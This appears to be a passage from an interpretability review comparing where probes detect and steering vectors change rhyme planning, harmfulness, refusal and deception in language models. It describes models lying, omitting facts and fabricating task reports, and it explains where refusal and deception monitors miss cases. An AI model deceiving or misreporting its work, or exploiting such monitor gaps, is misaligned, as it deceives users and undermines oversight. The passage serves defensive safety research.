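Overwriting the last word at every layer also changes the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B, presumably because the newline then copies the new word. An experimenter who ran only this test would not notice anything unusual about this model.

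Changing the rhyme by intervening at the last word is also poor evidence of planning. In the lowest layers, replacing the activation at that word is nearly the same as changing the word in the prompt. Any model that can rhyme will then rhyme with the new word, even if it doesn't compute the rhyme until just before it writes the rhyming word.

The 100 samples behind each figure come from only five prompt pairs, so they are not independent, and the success rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs. Ma and Rui therefore repeated the comparison by steering with ten rhyme sounds and many more prompts. Steering the newline gave the target rhyme in 85% to 95% of cases in layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3-27B, but had no clear effect in the other two large models. The handover looks well supported, though its exact size is uncertain.

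Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found a similar gap between what probes could predict and what patching could change. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal. At the last token of the prompt, probes could predict which of four common animals would appear, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 in Llama-3-8B. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced that token's activations at all layers with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The other animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases in every model. However, the rest of the prompt was unchanged and could have led the models to the original animal.

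### Five heads in Gemma-3-27B

Ma and Rui next asked which attention heads carry information about the rhyme to the newline. Patching the output of one head at a time, in layers 27 to 45, had no measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by how strongly each attends from the newline to the last word. Patching the top three together still had almost no effect, although each put at least 95% of its attention on that word. Patching the top five together redirected 46% of the rhymes, about three quarters of the effect of replacing the whole activation at the best layer.

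A head's output in the "fear" run can also reflect other differences between the runs, so Ma and Rui used path patching to isolate the route from the last word through the heads to the newline. They ran the "fright" prompt with only its last word's activation replaced and recorded what each head wrote to the newline. They then reran the original prompt, inserting only those recorded outputs. The same five heads now redirected 57% of the rhymes, or 90% of the reference effect. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect, and neither did patching MLPs at the newline. With five prompt pairs, the difference between 46% and 57% may be chance.

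It is less clear why patching five heads works and patching three doesn't. The unpatched heads may keep supplying the original rhyme, as the unpatched answer tokens did when Cheng and Zhang tried to switch tasks. The measure may also exaggerate the jump, because it records only whether a line takes the new rhyme. Patching three heads could move the model most of the way to a new rhyme and still score zero. Recording the probabilities of the two rhymes would show which explanation is right.

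The path from the last word to the newline also leaves open whether the newline holds a chosen word or only the requirement that the line end like "fear", with "appear" chosen later. To distinguish these, Maar and colleagues tried to steer between two rhyming words, "night" and "light", at the newline. This changed a word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, less than steering between sounds did. The newline in these models therefore seems to carry mainly the sound, whereas the features in Haiku stood for particular words.

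### Two copies of the rhyme

Maar and colleagues steered 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They computed the steering vectors from 85 first lines for each rhyme sound and added them at a single token. Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in every model, usually in the lower layers. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B. Ma and Rui found nothing at the newline in Gemma-3-12B, which is larger than Gemma2 9B, so size alone doesn't explain which models use the newline.

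They also blocked attention to each token in Gemma3 27B. With either the last word or the newline blocked, the model still rhymed well. With both blocked, it mostly failed. (The newline itself must still have been able to read the last word, or it could not have supplied the rhyme.)

This is consistent with the handover, even though the model can evidently rhyme without the newline. A patch at layer 33 puts one rhyme at the newline and leaves another at the last word, and the model usually uses the one at the newline. Blocking the newline removes its copy without adding a conflicting one, so the model can use the last word. Both interventions were needed to show that changing the newline is often sufficient to redirect the rhyme, but that the newline isn't necessary for rhyming.

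The attention heads that read the rhyme during the second line give more direct evidence of where the model gets it when producing later text. Maar and colleagues steered the newline in Gemma2 9B and found that two heads passed on most of the effect. Copying only these heads' steered outputs into an unsteered run, at the current token, recovered 59% to 93% of the change in the next word's score in four couplets. Both heads attend to the last word of the first line as well as the newline, so the newline isn't the only source. They attend to these tokens throughout the second line, but what they read usually matters only near the end of that line.

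Hanna and Ameisen describe features in Qwen3 that also act late, becoming active when a line of verse is about to end and making the model attend back to the end of the first line. Boosting these features at the start of the second line made models above 0.6 billion parameters produce the rhyme more than two words early. Suppressing them cut the rhyming rate below 20% on couplets that those models had rhymed correctly.

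A planned length works in a similar way. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) reports that the token naming the unit of length stops mattering after layer 18, where three heads attend to it from the sentence being written. One head is most active early in the sentence, one in the middle and one at the end. An edit at a single decoding step could therefore miss much of this attention.

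### Does the rhyme shape the line?

Hanna and Ameisen say a model plans when its internal representation of a future word causes it both to write that word (forward planning) and to write a context that suits it (backward planning). Looking up a rhyme at the end of a line does not meet this definition. In their example, "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Qwen3-14B usually gets "an" right, and suppressing its features for the planned word makes "an" less likely, so the model is planning, though only one word ahead.

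Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in couplets. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound and boosted those from another couplet. With this steering, the larger models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60% in Qwen3-14B. The wording of the second line also changed, but it did not suit the new rhyme any better. When they removed the last word from the original and steered versions of that line and had the steered model finish both, it produced the new rhyme equally often.

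Maar and colleagues reached a conclusion more favourable to planning. They too removed the last word of the second line, but they also removed the whole first line, so the remaining text had no line to rhyme with. All 23 models still filled the gap with the intended rhyme sound more often than chance. The topic of the poem could explain some of this, since a first line that ends in "night" may lead to a second line about light. But when the second line had been written under steering towards a different sound, the models filled the gap with that sound at nearly the usual rate, even though the first line had still ended in the old one.

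These results are compatible. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering, and either the first line or the steering can push the model towards a rhyme strongly enough to hide a small effect of the words in between. The test without the first line is more sensitive, but a slight shift in word choice can register as planning. Qwen3 models probably do favour words that lead to their rhyme as they write, without composing the whole line around it.

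As with the steered refusal that began with "Sorry", an edit may affect the ending only through the words it has already changed. Maar and colleagues checked for this with questions such as how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost. They steered Gemma3 27B towards the answer 1 at the question mark. The model then wrote "is" instead of "are" in 93% of cases and went on to write "1" in 58%. When they supplied "is" in the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1", so the changed verb can't explain the changed number. The effect was unusually strong for this question. Over the whole test set, steering changed a 3 to a 1 only about 9% of the time.

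### The token next to the output

A site can also look important because it is close to the output. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) repeated the Anthropic sweep on open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using prompts that stopped just before the rhyme word. Injecting a rhyme had a detectable effect in 247 of 444 combinations of poem and rhyme. In all 247, the effective position was the last token of the prompt, and injecting at the newline had no effect. But random features also had their largest effect at the last token, though it was far smaller. The location of the peak therefore showed where an intervention most affects the output, and gave little evidence about where the model had chosen a rhyme.

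Jacopin then ended the prompt at the newline and let the models write the whole line. The injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme stayed the same. Here the newline comes immediately before the output, so an intervention there can directly affect the first word. That effect can't explain the result in Haiku, where the injected word appeared at the end of the line.

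In a final test, Jacopin replaced the newline's activations at every layer with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. This agrees with the other evidence that small models don't use the newline, and it doesn't depend on having found the right features. Jacopin presents the result as a limit on how far the Haiku finding generalises rather than a refutation.

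Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, tested neighbouring tokens for a different kind of plan, the position of the correct answer when a model writes a multiple-choice question. Models favour certain positions, and Llama models often choose A. Probes on the question could predict the position before the model had written any options, and in most models they worked best at the question's final token. In Llama-3.2-3B, however, steering worked better one token earlier. In a set of 200 questions with A as the answer, steering the penultimate token at layer 13 moved the answer to B in more than 22% of cases. Steering the final token did so in at most 16% to 17%, at layers 1 and 2.

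Tang and colleagues suggest that the final token is usually a question mark, whose activations vary too little between questions to give a useful steering vector. But probes do best at that token, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. They also computed each vector at the token where they applied it, so their comparison of the final and penultimate tokens changes both the vector and the site. Applying the penultimate token's vector at the final token would show which of the two makes the difference.

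The 22% is also not a clean measure of a planned position. Random vectors of the same length moved 8% to 10% of the answers to B, so part of the effect comes from disturbing the model. Steering also sometimes changed the question itself. In one case, the answer moved from A to B as intended, but the question changed from one about the world's largest desert (the Sahara) to one about the largest continent (Asia).

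## Harmfulness and refusal: the end of the request and the end of the prompt

Chat models learn during training to refuse harmful requests. A model could first recognize that a request is harmful and then refuse it, or it could just learn which requests to answer with "Sorry". *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* tied refusal to one direction, the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless instructions at the last token of the prompt. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, asked whether such a direction represents harmfulness at all. They compared activations at the last token with those at a token a few places earlier and found what look like two different signals.

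### What each token can see

Chat software follows the user's request with a template, a few fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. The end of the request is the last token of the request itself, and the end of the prompt is the last token of the template. The model has access to the whole request at both positions, but to the template only at the end of the prompt.

The template is the same for every request, so it adds no information about any particular request. If the tokens at the end of the request and the end of the prompt hold different information, the model must either have processed the request further between them or be preparing its answer at the second token.

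### Sorting the exceptions

Models mostly refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so activations that separate these two groups could reflect either harm or refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at the exceptions, which are harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. They used plain requests with no attempt at disguise. One of their scores for an exception with activation $h$ is

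$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmful, refused}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmless, accepted}}),$$

where each $\mu$ is the average activation of one of the two ordinary groups at the same token and layer. A positive score puts the exception with the refused harmful requests.

| Exception | Closer group at the end of the request | Closer group at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| harmful but accepted | harmful, refused | harmless, accepted |
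| harmless but refused | harmless, accepted | harmful, refused |

The last token of the request groups requests by harmfulness, while the last token of the prompt groups them by whether the model refuses. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also examines the other template tokens and a few tokens before them. Averaged over the middle layers, only the last token of the request grouped both accepted harmful requests and refused harmless requests by harmfulness in every model.

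The researchers raise an objection to their own reading of the second token. Requests might also cluster there by harmfulness as the model classifies it, and the model might accept some harmful requests because it misclassifies them as harmless. It would then have to replace a correct classification with a wrong one within a few template tokens, which seems odd but not impossible. The clusters don't show which reading is correct, or whether the model uses either signal.

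### The reply inversion test

The next step was to turn the two signals into steering vectors:

$$v_{\text{harm}} = \bar h_{\text{request}}(\text{harmful}) - \bar h_{\text{request}}(\text{harmless}), \qquad v_{\text{ref}} = \bar h_{\text{prompt}}(\text{refused}) - \bar h_{\text{prompt}}(\text{accepted}).$$

The subscripts indicate which token the average activation $\bar h$ comes from. Adding either vector made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models refuse harmless requests, so the refusal rate can't show that the vectors do different things. The cosine similarity between them can't show this either, although it was only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

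Zhao and colleagues needed a question to which the two vectors would give opposite answers. They wrote that the user wants to make a cake, asked whether this could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. This inverts the usual pattern, because a harmful request now calls for an agreeable word and a harmless one for a word that sounds like refusal. A vector could do one of three things here:

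| If the vector... | harmless request | harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| makes the request seem more harmful | Certainly | Certainly |
| promotes words of refusal | No | No |
| has no effect on this question | No | Certainly |

Adding $v_{\text{harm}}$ changed the answer for the harmless request from "No" to "Certainly". The same vector makes the model refuse when it is given the request in the ordinary way, so the vector isn't simply promoting agreement. Both effects are consistent with the model treating the request as harmful.

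With $v_{\text{ref}}$ added, the answer for the harmless request generally stayed "No". A vector that did nothing would give the same result, so the harmful request is a better test. The unsteered model answers "Certainly" for that request, and in the researchers' example adding $v_{\text{ref}}$ changed the answer to "No". A vector that made requests seem more harmful would have left the answer as "Certainly".

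### Is "No" a refusal?

One could object that the refusal vector failed to produce a refusal in this test, because a model that says "No" here is answering the question rather than declining to answer it. That would cast doubt on whether "refusal vector" is the right name.

The researchers reply that their "refusal rate" in this test is the share of "No" answers, whereas elsewhere they count stock phrases such as "Sorry". They call the vector a "refusal direction" because it makes the model produce words that mean refusal, with the context determining which words. They say that if the prompt didn't ask for "Certainly" or "No", the steered model could sometimes decline outright and sometimes say something close to "No".

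This answer seems fair, but it narrows the claim. The vector may mainly affect the first word, with the rest of the refusal following from it. It is still unclear whether models also represent the decision to decline separately from the words that express it.

Having the model answer "A" for harmful and "B" for harmless would help the test distinguish a vector that changes the model's judgement from one that only promotes words of refusal. Only the first should still switch the letter.

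### Token, layer or contrast

The two vectors differ in more than the token. One comes from comparing harmful with harmless requests and the other from comparing refused with accepted ones, so the contrast differs too. Two later studies used the same pair of tokens:

| Study | Contrast at the end of the request | Contrast at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | harmful or harmless | refused or accepted |
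| Husieva and Alvarez | harmful or harmless | model complied or did not |
| Chua and colleagues | harmful or harmless | harmful or harmless |

Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, studied long conversations with three models and again found only weak alignment between the harmfulness and refusal directions. But their design changes the token and the contrast together, so it doesn't show which one accounts for the weak alignment.

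In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied only the token position. Using the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, they computed the difference in activations between the two sets at the end of the request and again at the end of the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two resulting directions were most similar around layer 12 and differed most between layers 20 and 28. Changing the token position alone can therefore give a different direction, but only at some layers.

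The choice of which examples to compare can also separate harmfulness from refusal. Chua and colleagues also averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of the model's answers. They computed a harmfulness direction by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, and a refusal direction by comparing refusals with harmful answers to the same requests. Although both directions came from the same tokens, they were nearly orthogonal at layer 27, and each was aligned with its counterpart from the prompt. Harmful answers are added in one difference and subtracted in the other, which lowers the cosine, so a value near zero doesn't prove that the directions have nothing in common. At layer 12, all four directions lay close to a single axis.

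Researchers could therefore conclude that harmfulness and refusal are one thing if they worked only at layer 12, or two if they worked only at layer 27. The alignment between the prompt and answer directions at layer 27 also suggests that the end of the prompt carries something specific to refusal there, because the answer direction is computed by comparing behaviour with the request held fixed. However, these results only measure angles between averages. Repeating the reply inversion test with vectors from layer 12 would show whether the two directions also have similar effects there.

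Other work supports a division by depth. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that attention in early layers contributes most to separating harmful from harmless requests, while late MLPs write most of the evidence for refusal. In the multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), this separation peaks at layer 9. The change in activations that accompanies refusal grows from a length of 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, though part of that growth may only reflect the larger activations of later layers.

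In that model, the change was nearly orthogonal to the harm direction at every layer, with cosines of at most 0.10. In Llama, by contrast, the refusal and harm directions nearly coincided at layer 12. The models differ, but so do the measures of refusal, and a measure based on what changes when the model refuses is less likely to also capture harmfulness.

Separate signals can still be connected. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) describes a patching experiment that swapped the output of harm-detecting attention heads between paired harmful and neutral prompts. In five of six models, the contribution of a second set of heads, which promote refusal, changed accordingly. Putting the harmful output into the neutral run accounted for 39% to 71% of the normal gap between the runs, and the reverse swap accounted for 20% to 35%. One would expect this asymmetry if other components also pass on the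 harm signal, as in the earlier example with the maximum.

A third candidate is the token right after the key phrase of the request, which can come well before the request ends. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) places most of the construction of refusal there. If so, refusal may begin at this earlier token and reach the end of the prompt only afterward.

The final token also seems to hold more than a tendency to refuse. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals for safety with refusals for lack of knowledge, using the final prompt token. Steering along the two directions generally made refusals more common, with large effects in Llama models and smaller ones in Gemma models, and also affected the reason the model gave. These effects are hard to reconcile with the view that activations at the end of the prompt carry only a shallow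 signal for words like "Sorry". Perhaps $v_{\text{ref}}$ looks shallow because it averages over different reasons for refusing.

### What the harmful examples have in common

Maruyama and Pace show a different problem with these contrasts. They computed harmfulness directions at layer 15 for each of 39 published training checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, using harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless prompts from another. The directions separated held-out prompts very well even near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing.

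The wording of the prompts was the likely cause. When a language model rephrased the test prompts, the score for some kinds of harm at early checkpoints dropped from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0.5 is chance. At initialisation, the score came close to chance only when the harmless prompts were edited copies of the harmful ones with the same structure.

Chua and colleagues also took harmful and harmless prompts from two different collections. A difference in style between the collections could affect both tokens and make the two directions look more alike than the underlying signals are. This might explain part of the agreement at layer 12, but not why it disappears later.

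Training history makes the two concepts even harder to separate. The largest single shift in Maruyama and Pace's directions came with supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example answers. Directions from later checkpoints steered the finished model's refusals much more effectively than directions from pretraining. So the direction called "harmfulness" may include something the model acquired while learning to refuse.

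Adding the directions sometimes raised the refusal rate to nearly 100%, while subtracting them had only a modest effect. Maruyama and Pace take this as a sign that harmfulness is only one input to refusal. But the unsteered model refused about 31% of the test prompts, so the rate had much more room to rise than to fall, which exaggerates the asymmetry. Maruyama and Pace also note that refusal is only a proxy for harmfulness in their steering tests.

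Computing four vectors at every layer could separate the effect of the token from that of the contrast. Two vectors, one at each token, would compare harmful with harmless requests among those the model accepts. The other two, also one at each token, would compare refused with accepted requests among the harmful ones. In the reply inversion test, vectors from the same token should have similar effects if the token determines what a vector means, while vectors from the same contrast should have similar effects if the contrast does.

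### Neutral instructions

A steering vector's effect can also depend on what else the prompt contains. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* (2026) reports that models of several types and sizes refuse harmful requests less often when the prompt also includes neutral instructions. In Qwen3-1.7B, these instructions appear to shift the geometry of refusal. Steering with a vector computed from prompts without them was not enough to restore refusal, but steering with vectors related to the instructions, rather than to refusal, did restore it.

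The success of the other vectors shows that refusal in this setting does depend on a linear direction, or at least that steering can still affect refusal. Someone who tried only the first vector might conclude the opposite. However, these results don't show that the model normally uses its representation of instructions to refuse.

Neutral instructions also make the two positions harder to define. If they come after the harmful part of a message, the last token of the user's text is no longer the last token of the harmful request. An experimenter who still takes the last token of the user's text would then be reading the end of the neutral instructions.

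### What a monitor would measure

A monitor that reads the end of the request measures how closely the activation resembles activations from the harmful examples used to build the monitor. At best, this reflects how strongly the model represents the request as harmful, but it doesn't predict whether the model will comply. A monitor at the end of the prompt comes closer to predicting the model's behaviour, so it would tend to flag harmless requests that the model is about to refuse and miss harmful ones that it is about to answer.

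Zhao and colleagues built a monitor of the first kind, called Latent Guard. It correctly classified 75% of one group of harmful requests that Qwen2 had accepted, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. Accepted requests are the hardest cases for a monitor that reads refusal. Reading harmfulness should help most with these requests, but Latent Guard still misclassified a quarter of them.

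The distinction also matters for repairing a model that fails to refuse. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that such a model may no longer represent the harm, or may represent it without acting on it. The first problem calls for more or better safety data, and the second for repairing the step from recognition to refusal. Refusal rates alone can't distinguish the two problems, but a probe at the end of the request might, if it has been checked against harmless requests with similar wording.

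A probe built on single requests may not work on long conversations. Husieva and Alvarez found that harmful and harmless conversations became easier to separate as they went on, and that removing the earlier turns generally made them harder to separate. Directions from single requests were also less reliable than directions from the conversations. Chua and colleagues found that activations during the answer could show harmfulness even when those at the end of the request had not, though for one class of requests the signal stayed weak there too. Monitoring the answer would catch some of what a monitor on the first token misses, but only after the model has started to write.

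## Deception and evaluation awareness: reading a signal and changing behaviour

A monitor for deception needs a place where the model's activations separate honest answers from deceptive ones, while making the model more honest requires a vector that changes what it writes. A probe and a steering vector can come from the same activations, but experiments on deception, and on models' recognition that they are being tested, suggest that the same tokens and layers often don't serve both purposes.

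### Deception that nobody asked for

In most experiments on deception, researchers tell the model to lie. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, also studied lies that the model tells without being told to. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, received a system prompt containing a fact and a reason to hide it. In one scenario, the model compiles safety logs for a factory where a guard failure has injured a worker, and reporting this will bring heavy fines. The user then asks whether a guard failure caused an injury. The model may answer honestly, invent something (fabrication) or leave out the relevant truth (omission).

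Luikham trained probes at layer 35 to tell honest answers from deceptive ones. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on honest answers and the accuracy on deceptive answers, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Probe trained on | Probe applied to | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| spontaneous, response tokens | spontaneous, response tokens | 0.93 |
| spontaneous, last prompt token | spontaneous, last prompt token | 0.53 |
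| spontaneous, response tokens | instructed, response tokens | 0.98 |
| instructed, last prompt token | spontaneous, response tokens | 0.89 |

The probe in the second row classified most answers as deceptive, including about seven in ten of the honest ones. It did little better at the other layers tested, from 20 to 40. Yet the model always chose its most probable next token, so the prompt alone determined whether it would deceive. The information must therefore have been somewhere in the activations on the prompt, but this probe could not read it from the last token.

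Luikham then computed steering vectors from the same two places by averaging the differences between deceptive and honest examples. All the vectors had the same length, and every run added them at all tokens in layers 19 to 32. These are the results for omission on the spontaneous prompts with a coefficient of −1, which should make the model more honest. GPT-4.1 Mini rated omission and coherence on a scale from 0 to 100. Perplexity measures how badly the steered model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

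| Vector | Omission | Coherence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 49.7 | 100 | 4.8 |
| spontaneous, last prompt token | 14.0 | 100 | 8.5 |
| spontaneous, response tokens | 55.2 | 82 | 64.5 |
| instructed, last prompt token | 17.4 | 99 | 7.3 |
| instructed, response tokens | 26.3 | 99 | 14.0 |
| six random directions | 44.7 to 59.9 | | 5.1 to 5.2 |

The vector from the last prompt token reduced omission most, even though the probe was nearly useless there. The vector from the response tokens, where the probe worked well, seems to have made omission slightly worse.

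However, the score of 55.2 lies within the range for random directions, so it is no evidence that the vector promotes omission. Lower coherence may also have contributed to the score, because a garbled answer tends to leave out the fact that the user asked about. The coherence score of 82 for these answers may itself be too high. In a manual check, answers that the AI judge scored below 90 for coherence averaged 50 from the judge and 24 from the human rater.

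At half the strength (−0.5), the vector from the response tokens does reduce omission to 37.4, below the random range of 47.4 to 55.1, and coherence stays at 99. It therefore failed at −1 partly because the strength was too high. A fairer comparison uses strengths at which the two vectors do similar damage to ordinary text. At −0.5, this vector raises perplexity to 8.0, about as much as the vector from the last prompt token does at −1, where omission falls to 14.0. The last prompt token is still clearly the better source.

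The model rarely fabricated without an instruction, and its average fabrication score was 6.2. Subtracting the spontaneous vector from the response tokens unexpectedly raised this to 20.4, well above the range of 4.1 to 10.5 for random directions. Coherence was 99, so garbled answers can't explain the increase. Subtracting the vector from the last prompt token lowered the score to 3.6. Among the few scenarios where the model had originally fabricated, this subtraction made 86% of the answers honest. Random directions did so in 35% of cases on average, so a good part of the effect doesn't require a direction specific to deception.

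The choice of token mattered less when Luikham added the vectors to induce deception. At +1, the spontaneous vectors raised omission to 87.8 and fabrication to 45.9 when taken from the last prompt token, and to 77.8 and 40.8 when taken from the response tokens.

These results come from one model, tested on scenarios that another model wrote. The AI judge agreed with a human on 85% of fabrication ratings and 82% of omission ratings. Every run steered all tokens, so the experiment compares the positions that vectors were taken from, not the positions where they were applied. It therefore can't show which positions are best for intervention, although Luikham concludes that they differ from the best positions for detection. The extraction result agrees with the earlier finding that vectors for ordinary concepts work best when they are taken from just before the answer.

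### How a weak signal can give a strong vector

A probe can only separate two groups if the gap between them is large compared with the variation within each. Suppose the scores of honest and deceptive examples both follow normal distributions with standard deviation $\sigma$, and their means are $d$ apart. The chance that a random deceptive example scores higher than a random honest one is then

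$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and 0.5 is chance. Luikham's probes for spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.604 at the last prompt token and 0.981 on the response tokens. Under these assumptions, the gaps are about $0.37\sigma$ and $2.9\sigma$.

A steering vector keeps the direction of the difference but not its size, because the researcher rescales it. A gap of $0.37\sigma$ is too small to classify single examples, but averaging over many examples can still find its direction. Once rescaled, the vector can steer the model as strongly as any other.

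A signal that detects deception well can also be a poor target for intervention. Once the model is writing a lie, its activations reflect the text of the lie as well as whatever led to it. A monitor can use both to detect deception, but a vector averaged over the response will include much that results from deceiving, and changing that may have little effect on the decision to deceive.

Similarity between vectors was no guide to their effects either. At layer 35, the spontaneous and instructed vectors from the last prompt token were almost orthogonal, with cosines of 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission, yet both kinds suppressed spontaneous omission. The vectors from the response tokens had cosines of 0.52 and 0.44. (Layer 35 is just above the steered layers, so the angles there could be different.)

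### Lying at the template tokens

When the prompt does ask for a lie, much of the computation seems to happen at the tokens just before the answer. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie about simple facts, such as the capital of Australia. They converted the intermediate activations at the template tokens between the user's request and the reply into words, and found wrong answers such as "Sydney" before the model had started to reply.

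To test whether the model uses these tokens, they set the MLP outputs there to zero, five consecutive layers at a time. Doing this anywhere between about layers 1 and 15 made the model worse at lying, and it often told the truth instead. The largest drop came from the window around layer 2. The team then disrupted attention:

| Intervention | Layers where it disrupted lying |
|---|---|
| stop the template tokens reading the subject, such as "Australia" | around 10 |
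| stop the template tokens reading the words that ask for a lie | around 11 to 12 |
| zero the attention output at the last token | around 13 |

Huan and colleagues infer that the template tokens combine the subject with the intention to lie, and that the last token reads the result at around layer 13. They found a similar pattern at somewhat later layers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The exact layer boundaries are uncertain because each five-layer window also includes the effects of neighbouring layers.

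They also conclude that this use of the template tokens is specific to lying, because the same ablations had much less effect when the model was answering truthfully. That comparison seems too weak to us, because a model answers truthfully by default, but to lie it has to carry an extra instruction from the prompt to the answer. Ablating the tokens that carry the instruction would restore the default answer whatever the instruction was. A better control would use a different instruction that overrides the usual answer, such as telling the model to name a neighbouring country's capital when asked for Australia's. If the same ablations made the model answer Canberra, the template tokens would be carrying instructions in general.

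This could also explain why the last prompt token looks so different in the two studies. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, the prompt contains an instruction about whether to lie, which the template tokens can encode directly. In Luikham's spontaneous scenarios, honest and deceptive answers follow the same kind of prompt, with no such instruction for the last token to encode.

### Separate layers for detecting and steering

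Huan and colleagues steered layers 10 to 15, where their lying direction separated all 200 pairs of examples. Steering raised the rate of honest answers from 20% to 60%, even though the prompt asked for lies. However, the layers where a direction best detects lying are not necessarily the best layers to steer.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, chose the two separately in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For detection, they took the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on the training data. For steering, they had the model read a transcript and answer yes or no to a question such as whether the assistant in it was deceptive. With $P = p(\text{yes}) - p(\text{no})$, the effect of steering is

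$$E = \frac{P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{without}}}{P_{\text{with}} - P_{\text{without}}}.$$

Here "without" and "with" indicate whether a transcript shows the behaviour. They steered transcripts without it, intervening only on the transcript's tokens, and picked the block of five layers with the largest total effect.

| Property | Best layer for detection | Best block for steering |
|---|---|---|
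| deception | 12 | 11 to 15 |
| high stakes | 20 | 6 to 10 |
| sycophancy | 19 | 6 to 10 |

A conversation is "high stakes" if it could have serious consequences. For this property and for sycophancy, the steering block is about ten layers before the detection layer. This makes sense if later layers build the readable signal from something the earlier layers supply. An edit at layer 8 can influence that process, which is mostly finished before an edit at layer 20 takes effect.

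The layer that best detected deception, layer 12, lies within the steering block, but this may be an accident of the selection rule. The AUROC for deception was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, so layer 12 was barely better than several layers outside the block.

The steering blocks are also the best ones for changing how the model judges a transcript, which is different from changing how it behaves. Bajwa and Poesio steered the model while it wrote its own replies, and an AI judge scored the replies from 1 to 10 for the behaviour. On two sets of deception scenarios that differed from the training data, no vector they used moved the score by more than 1.4 points from 2.1 on one set, or 1.3 points from 6.7 on the other.

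The two measures can move in opposite directions. On mathematical questions where a user states a false belief, one vector at a coefficient of +1 raised judged sycophancy in the model's replies from about 1 to 9.4. The same vector shifted the model's yes/no answers about transcripts towards less sycophancy, with an effect of −0.92. Coherence was 4.2 at this strength, compared with 9.2 at half the strength, and each score averages only 24 replies. Still, the researchers might have found a different block if they had chosen layers by the replies.

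The method of computing a direction also matters. For deception and high stakes, logistic regression gave the best detector on new data, while the difference of averages gave the vector with the strongest effect on the yes/no answers. For sycophancy, the reverse was true. Luikham also used logistic regression for the probes and differences of averages for the vectors, so the gap between reading and steering in that study reflects a change of method as well as token.

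### Before an agent misreports its work

A monitor has more time to act when the model is an agent, meaning that it carries out a task over many calls. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B tasks that it could not complete, for instance because a tool was broken or a file did not exist. Some runs ended with an honest report of the problem and others with a guess or a fabricated file. In each run, they marked the decisive step, the first call whose output revealed whether the run would end honestly.

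A detector trained on activations from every layer, averaged over the response tokens of all earlier calls, predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 89.4%. The AUROC was 90.4% when the last seven calls before the decisive step were left out. Detectors of this kind, applied from the start of a run, performed at chance after one call (51.2% on average) and reached 80.0% after ten.

The activations reflect how the task is going, so this result may not mean that the agent decides to deceive many calls in advance. An agent that has met a certain series of errors may be more likely to fabricate later, even if it has not decided anything yet. The two AUROCs may also come from different runs, because a run with seven or fewer earlier calls has none left once the researchers remove seven.

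Steering gives some evidence that these signals matter. When the detector flagged a run, Li and colleagues added an honesty vector at the current last token, in every layer, for the rest of the run. This is how the 264 flagged runs in the test set turned out:

| Outcome without steering | Runs | Honest with steering |
|---|---|---|
| deceptive | 216 | 121 (56.0%) |
| honest | 48 | 35 (72.9%) |

Overall, honest runs rose from 50.0% to 71.6% of the test set. However, 13 flagged runs changed from honest to deceptive, which suggests that part of the effect comes from disturbing the model, since a vector that only promoted honesty should not have made those runs deceptive. Li and colleagues report no control with random directions, which removed about a third of fabrications in Luikham's experiment. A similar effect here would account for more than half of the 56.0%.

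The experiment steered every layer with vectors averaged over tokens and calls, so the result also gives little evidence about where or when a false report is determined. Steering a single call per run, early in some runs and late in others, could help find when this happens.

### Why developers steer against evaluation awareness

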